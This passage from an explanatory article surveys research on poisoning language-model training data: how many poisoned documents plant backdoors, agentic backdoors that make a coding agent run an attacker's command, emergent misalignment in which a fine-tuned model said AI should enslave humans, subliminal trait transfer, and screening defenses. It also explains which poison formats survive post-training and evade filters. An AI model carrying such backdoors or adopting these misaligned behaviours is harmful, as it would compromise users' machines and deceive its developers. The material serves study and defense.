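In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even though a few hundred could be a large share of a fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the attack was meant to make the model switch to German, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

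They also searched for a formula to fit the Llama results, where n is the number of examples in the set and β is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, n^(−0.86^β) approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at 86%. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to reach 80%, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one summarises their data but is a poor guide to larger sets. Their formula for pretraining has no term for corpus size.

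Training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to a sixteenth. The success rate also depended on the order of the examples, dropping to nearly zero when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and enough clean examples followed. Poison was most effective when scattered at random, and developers normally use random order.

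*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a software tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the data. But the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples.

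The clean examples in those runs helped the attacker by hiding the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With less clean data, the models tended to misbehave on ordinary prompts too, where somebody would notice. So a developer who adds clean data to dilute the poison may only make the backdoor harder to detect.

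The number of poisoned documents does not predict the effect of every fine-tuning attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, the poisoned share of the data mattered, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poison that became stronger when diluted with clean data. Neither a low count nor a low share is a safe reason to ignore a contaminated fine-tuning set.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

A model that can run commands on someone's computer could do more damage than one that outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could plant a backdoor in such a model. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Clean post-training, with about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, then turned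 each model into an agent that translates requests into computer commands.

The planted behaviour was running a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The team used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was text that occurs naturally on a particular target's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the poisoning. The table gives success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three runs. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

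| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is fair for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, since the attacker needs to succeed only once, and 50.9% is the right figure for a single encounter. With the rare string, the successes came mostly from a small group of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²), but the actual figure was 10.5%. A tester who runs a few prompts many times each could therefore miss the backdoor completely, and would do better to use many different prompts.

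The results depended heavily on how the poison was written. Some documents imitated conversations in which the agent obeyed the trigger, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for that command. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the imitated conversations gave 3.2% and the prose statements gave 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than it corrects a learned factual claim. The prose statements are also harder to filter out of a corpus than the imitated conversations.

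Poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts after post-training, and clean models never issued it at all. The poisoned models also performed about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks.

The steep rise with model size is the most alarming part of the table, but it is based on only three sizes, and results varied a lot between runs. Runs of the 1.7 billion parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% in the "any of 32" test with ordinary text. Every model in the table trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 170 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, which could explain part of the difference in results.

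For the same reason, the table can't show whether count or share matters. All the models had the same count and share of poison, about 500,000 documents containing 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also ran some smaller tests with less poison, with one run for each setting. When they cut the share to 0.0005% for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger, the agent still issued the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 tries per prompt, and on none without the trigger. That share is 2,500 documents or 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable gibberish backdoor.

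In further tests, each model's training corpus was proportional to the model's size, and 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. This does not refute Souly and colleagues, because the documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text in the gibberish attack. The behaviour was also harder to teach and had to survive post-training.

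The closest thing to a test of count against share is a set of runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string:

| Parameters | Corpus | Poison share | Success in any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents, their share of the training data, nor model size explains these results. The attack worked far better on the middle model here than in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Each row reports a single run, so chance may account for most of the variation. Nobody yet seems to know how much poisoned data this kind of backdoor needs.

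### Changing a model's opinions without a trigger

Someone who wants a model to favour a product or repeat a false claim doesn't need a trigger, but without one, the poisoned text has to compete with all the other training text on the subject. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included praise for one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without this praise did so a little over half the time.

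They set the poison by share, but because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the amounts are easy to work out. That makes a comparison possible that Graf and colleagues don't draw themselves:

| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the promoted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
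| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models that trained on similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts, even when the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. A share of 0.001% moved the larger model almost four times as far as the smaller one. This gives some support for measuring poison by its amount rather than its share, even where there is no trigger. The evidence is weaker than that from the gibberish experiments, because the larger model may learn faster and because the shift seems to level off at around 20 points. The poison was also very repetitive, since it came from only 40 short texts for each pair of companies.

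Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3 billion parameter model about 14%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, as the backdoor was strongest in their largest agents. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning data doesn't include the secret trigger, so it has no examples that would train the backdoor away. General training in giving balanced answers, however, could easily affect a preference between two carmakers. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

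Inserting false medical claims is a more dangerous version of the same attack. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (January 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical statements, yet scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The team also compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as the one between a drug and the disease it treats. This check caught about 92% of the harmful content. It doesn't require access to the training data, so a hospital could use it on a finished model it has bought. However, it only works for the kinds of claims that the graph records.

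### How general damage grows with the poison share

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. The poisoned share of the training data is the natural measure for this kind of damage, because clean text on the same subjects counteracts the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how quickly the damage grows. They defined damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so a rise from 20 to 21 is 5% damage.

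The simplest theory predicts that damage grows with the square of the share. Take a model with a single parameter θ. Its loss on clean text is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and its loss on poisoned text is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. If a share ε of the text is poison, training minimises

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the poison moves the parameter in proportion to its share. The loss on clean text rises from 0 to ε²/2. Doubling ε therefore doubles the movement and quadruples the increase in loss. The loss rises slowly at first because it is flat at its minimum. Halder and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for models with any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and training reaches the minimum.

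Their real models did not follow it. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with gibberish or with passages that switched to French. The damage was roughly proportional to a fractional power of ε, and the exponent varied with model size and training length.

To explain how that could happen, they looked at heavy-tailed data, in which extreme examples are rare but common enough to matter. In their theory, the chance that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), so with a tail parameter q of 3, one example in 1,000 is larger than 10. A learner should not ignore these rare examples, because they carry useful information. But if any single example can have a huge influence, a poisoned one can too. The theory therefore caps each example's influence at τ. A higher cap preserves more of the genuine information but lets the poison do more harm,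 and the best cap depends on how much poison there is.

What follows depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If there are only a few examples per parameter, poison misses most parameters and hits a few of them hard. The proportion it hits is about ε, and each hit causes an error of about τ². For q = 3, and leaving out constants, the total damage is

τ^(−3) + ε × τ²

where the τ^(−3) is the cost of the genuine information lost to the cap. The best cap makes the two parts about equal, which happens at τ = ε^(−1/5). Each part is then ε^(3/5), so the damage grows as ε^0.6. For other tails, the power is q/(q + 2).

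If data is plentiful, every parameter gets a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and the poison shifts every parameter a little. The shift is about ε × τ, the cap adds an error of about τ^(−2), and the damage is the square of their sum. The shift and the cap's error are equal at τ = ε^(−1/3), where each is about ε^(2/3) and the damage is about ε^(4/3). More generally, when data is plentiful, the damage grows as ε^(2 − 2/q).

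| Case, with q = 3 for heavy tails | Damage grows as | Doubling the poison multiplies damage by | Removing half the poison cuts damage by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | ε² | 4 | 75% |
| Heavy tails, plentiful data | ε^1.33 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Heavy tails, few examples per parameter | ε^0.6 | 1.5 | 34% |

The last column matters most to a defender. Under the square law, even an imperfect filter removes most of the damage. With heavy tails and few examples per parameter, removing 99% of the poison would still leave about 6% of the damage (0.01^0.6), compared with 0.01% under the square law.

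These figures are exact only for a simplified regression model. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens in language models, because training stops before the model has fully learned the slowest patterns, which acts like a cap. Nobody has shown that 3 is the right tail parameter for web text, and the shares in their experiments were larger than those in backdoor studies. They warn that the pattern may not continue down to very small shares. The theory is a good reason not to assume the square law, but a developer can't use it to predict the damage to a particular model.

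### Larger models and more complex behaviour

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion, about 140 times as many. If the count rule held at that size, the 420,000 tokens of the gibberish attack would be about 0.000001% of the corpus. The rule may well hold, since nothing in the results suggests that it weakens as models grow, but the only evidence is the trend in much smaller models. Anthropic writes in its summary that it is still unclear whether the pattern continues.

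Developers also now train models for much longer relative to their size. Souly and colleagues trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the Olmo 3 pretraining mix has about 850 tokens per parameter of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Longer training puts more clean text between poisoned documents, so the fading of the poison's effect might matter more than it did in their runs.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived it, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived safety training, but researchers had inserted them by fine-tuning rather than through web text. Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish backdoor against realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can persist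 from pretraining text to a finished agent, but they needed far more than 250 documents to make it reliable.

Every backdoor here also has a simple, fixed response, such as gibberish, another language or one particular command. A more sophisticated attacker might want a coding model to add subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining text could teach a model to do this. It would probably take more examples, because the model would have to learn a skill as well as an association.

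It is also unclear whether to count poisoned documents or tokens. Documents averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish attack and about 200 in the agent attack, and no experiment has varied length alone. The stranger's 331 posts in the hill-farming example outnumber the 250 documents in the gibberish attack, but if the posts averaged 100 tokens each, they would total only 33,100 tokens, less than a tenth as much text. A cautious developer would use whichever measure gives the higher estimate of risk.

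A sensible planning assumption is that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model, whatever the size of its training corpus. Filters therefore have to be very effective. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the crawl and a filter catches 90% of them, the remaining 250 could still be enough to plant the backdoor.

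## Checking fine-tuning data for effects beyond its subject

Counting poisoned examples helps only if you can recognise them. That can be hard in a fine-tuning set, because training on one subject can change how a model behaves on subjects that aren't in the data. Researchers have made a model hostile to people by training it only on computer code, and have changed the language a model answers in by training it on lists of numbers.

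Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others, partly because the model has no separate parameters for each subject. Fine-tuning adjusts many of the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the answers in the fine-tuning set. If a training step improves those predictions but also changes how the model answers an unrelated question, such as one about marriage, nothing in the training corrects the change.

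### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the best-known case, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for ordinary help with a program, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without comment or warning.

On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested a contract killer to someone who was tired of their husband.

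The team measured this with eight open-ended questions, using another model to score each answer for harm and discarding incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0% of the time, and the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no change. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful behavior that the developer did not intend. The team selected the questions, so 20% is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

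Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not change like this, so the flaws in the code mattered, not just its subject. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad change either. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have found little wrong.

In the most informative comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the request. When the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class, training on the same answers did not make the model broadly misaligned. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent explains the difference, since secretly adding flaws to a user's program is malicious and supplying them on request is not. A scanner that checks only the answers would therefore give both datasets the same result, though only one is dangerous.

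The team also made a version that gave harmful answers only when the user's message contained a trigger. Even without a trigger, asking for the answer as Python code raised the rate of harmful answers, including in models that had seemed fine in the ordinary test. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. They left that instruction out of the training data, but numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were common in the sequences. The more closely a question resembled the training examples, the more often the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

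### A shared cause inside the model

The leading explanation is that some of a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or a way of responding, affect many kinds of output. Training on insecure code may lower the loss by strengthening a feature for malicious characters in general, which could be easier than learning a rule specific to code.

Betley and colleagues point to later work by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the model's activity. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have raised or lowered misalignment by adding such patterns to a model's activity or removing them. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation that the patterns cause misalignment, but they don't explain why training strengthens the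 broad feature instead of a narrow one. Betley and colleagues still call the cause an open question.

The misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code is not a side effect of safety training, because a pretrained model with no post-training also became misaligned. It is harder to say how badly, because that model answered everything with code and the researchers had to present the questions as part of a programming task. One answer was a script that displays the words "join my cult", which could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

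It is also unclear how far the result applies to honest mistakes. Most of the experiments used examples written at least partly by a language model. Wang and colleagues also trained models on incorrect answers written by people, which made the models broadly misaligned but also incoherent.

Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a good way to avoid misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to favour harmful answers more than those trained on secure code did. They were still improving at the coding task, so stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment would also have limited the skill they learned.

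### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader could find the flaws in insecure code, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from examples with nothing visibly wrong in them. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message). The teacher then continued sequences of numbers, and software discarded every reply that was not purely numbers in a fixed format. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining replies. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, though no example mentioned an animal.

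The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for maths problems. A student trained on reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned, even though the team had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The team also checked many examples by hand and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed the trait.

Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. The trait seems to depend on patterns specific to one model, because any capable model should have been able to learn a hidden meaning in the numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. The version of the study published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*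 (2026), adds that traits can also pass between models whose base models merely behave alike.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, if both started with the same parameters. An invented model with two parameters, u and v, shows why. Its output on number tasks is u + 0.5v, its liking for owls is v, and both parameters start at 0. Someone raises the teacher's v to 1, which makes the teacher's number output 0.5. The student's output is still 0, so it is 0.5 too low, and training raises each parameter in proportion to its effect on that output. With a step size of 0.1:

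u rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

v rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

The student now likes owls slightly more, although it trained only on numbers. In a different model, the number output might be u − 0.5v. The same training example would then lower v by 0.025, and the student would like owls slightly less. The theorem covers only the direction of one small step, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the eventual change will be large enough to notice.

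### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a cheap way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W₀ that it changes, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

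W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

α controls the strength of the change, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 (2 × 8 × 4,096), or 0.4% as many. A low rank also limits how many independent changes LoRA can make, so a change that helps with numbers may also affect other things.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 10,000 number sequences, each from a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers about animals mentioned a wolf. After training on numbers from the teacher that preferred wolves, the figure was 9.1% at LoRA rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals and never appeared for dolphins. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters.

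The system prompt mattered at least as much. A model trained at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. In practice, this is very close to a backdoor triggered by the system prompt, and a tester who used the wrong prompt would see almost no sign of it.

These results show that subliminal learning is fragile, but they don't establish the stronger claim in the paper's title. LoRA does not appear in the theorem. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher, although its training data contained neither images of digits nor the teacher's scores for them.

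*Homeopathic Learning* gives more direct evidence against the claim. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, learned to answer in German from number sequences at every LoRA rank tested from 1 to 64, and also with full fine-tuning. In most of the full fine-tuning runs the habit disappeared in later passes through the data, so Nief and colleagues are right that it is less stable there. LoRA was not sufficient either, since the LoRA models never answered in German when the team replaced the usual AdamW optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes, with a simpler one.

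Nief and colleagues also could not test the strongest results of Cloud and colleagues, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not disclose the service's method. On balance, LoRA settings strongly affect subliminal learning, but LoRA is not necessary for it. A developer can't rely on choosing a safe LoRA rank, because the rank that transmits a trait best varies by trait.

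### When clean data makes the poison work

Fine-tuning a model on a suspect batch alone can miss effects that appear only when the batch is combined with other data. *Homeopathic Learning* gives an example. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those sequences alone never answered in German. The original model, without the instruction, wrote 100,000 more sequences for users with other names or no name. A student trained on both sets answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt included the name Michael, and never when it didn't.

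Extra training does not explain the difference. The team trained another student on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the full mixture took, and that student still never answered in German. Without clean examples, even twenty times as many poisoned ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

When the team fixed the size of the set at 30,000 examples and varied the poison share, the German rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and 0% when all of them were. Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference in their fine-tuning runs, but these results suggest that their finding does not apply to every kind of poison.

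The effect also appeared in experiments that had nothing to do with number sequences:

| What the poisoned examples contain | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names from 1838 that people no longer use | Answers in a 19th-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
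| Handwritten digits with a white patch and the wrong label | Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came from an old book, not from a teacher model, so the effect does not require subliminal learning. But all the language experiments used two small open models and poisoned data that the researchers designed, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model.

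The misalignment result is the most worrying because it began with a safety measure. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a developer can reduce how much a model learns from bad examples by explicitly requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompts. This method, which they call inoculation prompting, resembles the request for flawed code in the experiment by Betley and colleagues. Inoculation prompting worked in four settings without much loss of the skills the developer wanted.

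In *Homeopathic Learning*, the poisoned examples were answers that game the grading of a task, each paired with an inoculation prompt. A model trained on 970 of them gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. The team then replaced 80% of the examples with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. The rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. It was 9.5% under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the normal prompt. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are somewhat inflated because they average each run's highest rate, but the difference between them is large.

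Mixing in good examples is also a known remedy for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data to cause it. This is compatible with the result in *Homeopathic Learning* because the bad examples there had a prompt that the good ones lacked, so the model could learn to misbehave only under that prompt. When the names were removed from the number sequences, nothing in the prompts distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings tested.

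The increase in misalignment also depends on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The misalignment rate was 15.7% when the clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, 9.7% when they were general instructions, and 6.0% when they were school maths problems, which was no higher than with the poisoned examples alone.

### A two-feature example

*Homeopathic Learning* bases its explanation on ridge regression, a method that predicts an outcome by adding up a weight for each feature of an example, with a penalty for large weights. Here the features are the number task, with weight t, and the name Michael, with weight m. The outcome is 1 if the teacher had the German trait and 0 if it didn't.

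A poisoned example has both features, so t + m should equal 1. A clean example has only the task, so t should equal 0. An ordinary question from Michael has only the name, so m is the predicted strength of the German habit. With 5,000 poisoned examples and n clean ones, training minimises

5,000 × (1 − t − m)² + n × t² + 50 × t² + 1,500 × m²

The last two terms are the penalty. It is heavier for m because a name is a small part of a prompt, and the model would have to change more to make so much depend on it. The values 50 and 1,500 are illustrative and come from the paper.

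At the minimum, a tiny change in either weight makes no difference to the total. With no clean examples, this gives

50t = 1,500m = 5,000 × (1 − t − m)

So t = 30m, and the unexplained part, 1 − t − m, is 0.3m. The three parts add up to 1, so 31.3m = 1 and m ≈ 0.03. Nearly all the weight goes to the task because that is the easiest way to fit the data.

With 100,000 clean examples, the coefficient of t rises from 50 to 100,050, so t is only 0.015m. Then 1.315m = 1, and m = 0.76. The clean examples contain the task without German, so only the name is left to explain the German in the poisoned ones.

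| Training set | Weight on the task | Weight on "Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| The same, with 100,000 clean number sequences | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| The same, with 100,000 examples of unrelated tasks | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The unrelated examples change nothing because they contain neither feature. This matches the experiment, where replacing the clean sequences with general instructions gave a German rate of 0%.

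The match between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% means little because the researchers chose the penalty values to illustrate the pattern. The formula fits other results less well. For a set of 30,000 examples, it predicts a peak when about half are poisoned. The measured peak was at 30%, though it moved when the team repeated the experiment. The formula also keeps m at about 0.03 for any amount of poison without clean examples, yet Gemma 3 4B learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone. The formula explains well why contrast helps, but it cannot be used to calculate a safe mixture.

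### Poisoned datasets and altered checkpoints

Developers often download fine-tuning datasets, and the models they fine-tune, from other people. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to attack coding agents. Either can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer, and to other malicious activity. Hu and colleagues planted a similar behaviour through web text, but an attacker who can supply the post-training data or the model itself does not have to get past web filters.

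A checkpoint can be bad even if its training data is clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could give a capable agent a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Inspecting the training set would not find the edit. The paper reports that advanced AI agents can detect the attack by spotting unusual edits to the model's parameters. A signed hash from the original developer would also reveal any later change to the file.

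### Checks before and after fine-tuning

The German experiment is a strong reason to test the full mixture, because testing the poisoned and clean sequences separately would have revealed no problem in either. Leaving out one source at a time shows which sources a problem depends on, but not which of them is to blame, since removing either half of the German mixture makes the habit disappear. To identify the source at fault, the developer needs to know where each half came from.

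For synthetic data, the provenance log should therefore name the exact model that wrote each example, the base model it came from and any fine-tuning it had. It should also include the full system prompt, even if the training examples leave it out. In the German experiment, nobody could have seen the problem in the numbers, but a log entry with the instruction to answer only in German would have made it obvious.

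Data generated by a teacher model is most suspect when the teacher and student share a base model. Using a teacher from a different model family should reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but it isn't a complete defence, because the attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* transfers between different models and seems to work by another mechanism.

Developers can also remove features that reveal which source an example came from, such as a special template or a tag with the teacher's name. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests this but does not test it as a defence. The nine runs without names are encouraging, though a real dataset may have identifying features that nobody notices. The risk can arise without an attacker. If a developer trains one student on answers from several specialised models and the medical one has a bad habit, the student might learn that habit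 only for medical questions.

After fine-tuning, the developer should ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions on subjects that the training set does not cover. Open-ended questions are important because the insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. The developer should repeat the questions in the format of the training data, under each system prompt used in training, and with any names or phrases that appear in only one source. Fine-tuning a comparison model on similar data from a trusted source also helps, because some changes come from fine-tuning in general.

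Suppose a developer asks 100 questions five times each, in four such versions. That takes 2,000 answers from each model, with 500 for each version. If harmful answers rise from 4% to 7% in one version, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.014

The rise of 0.03 is about twice that, which is just enough to take seriously. The calculation treats the 500 answers as independent, but answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. Adding new questions would reduce this uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

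A rise from 0% to 72% would be obvious with far fewer answers, but only if one of the versions included the name Michael. The developer can list the system prompts and templates fairly easily, but has to search the data itself to find a rare word that an attacker has put in a few hundred examples.

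## Screening a corpus for poisoned text

A word-frequency check can find a planted word by dividing how often each word appears in the suspect data by how often it appears in similar data that the developer trusts. Suppose the made-up word "velquist" appears 300 times in a fine-tuning set of two million words but never appears in a trusted set of the same size. The check counts a missing word as appearing once to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio for "velquist" is 300. If "water" appears 400 times in the fine-tuning set and 380 times in the trusted set, its ratio is 1.05. The developer picks a cut-off and removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above it.

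Finding poisoned text by counting words is much harder on a web crawl, because huge numbers of names, product codes and misspellings are common in one crawl and missing from another. Word counts also can't catch poison that uses ordinary words at ordinary frequencies.

### Perplexity, quality filters and embeddings

A perplexity check uses a language model to find improbable text. It would easily have flagged the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes a version that finds individual suspicious words by measuring how each one affects the perplexity of the text around it. If a sentence has a perplexity of 400 with a certain word and 50 without it, the word probably doesn't belong. That version checks what users type into a finished model, but the same calculation works on training data. Perplexity checks also tend to flag tables, poetry and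 dialect, and they miss false statements written in fluent prose.

Existing quality filters are a poor substitute for screening aimed at poisoned text. When Graf and colleagues planted their comments, 5.5% of the affected pages passed the filters, compared with 7.2% when the original comments were left in place. Most of the rejected pages would therefore have failed anyway, and the poison made little difference. The filters score whole pages, and the planted comments averaged about 38 words. Removing duplicate documents caught none of the planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest screening comments separately and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see which comments are new.

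Some screens use embeddings to compare texts by meaning instead of wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text, so texts about similar things have similar embeddings. Software can group the embeddings and look for small, tight clusters, such as 300 documents written from one template, or for texts unlike anything else in the corpus.

Screening for unusual text fails when the poison resembles the text around it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that looked like normal questions and answers on the subject. Most configurations found none of them. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for images with captions, where its method suppressed a range of attacks by looking for patterns that many examples share. The method doesn't require an estimate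 of how much of the data is poisoned, but it can flag harmless patterns in a clean corpus, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

### Judges, classifiers, paraphrasing and tracing

A language model can act as a judge by reading each document with instructions on what to look for. It can catch poison that no word count would reveal, but reading a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it. Judging a whole corpus with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for training. A trained classifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples of clean and poisoned text. It takes far less computation to run, but may not recognise an attack unlike those examples.

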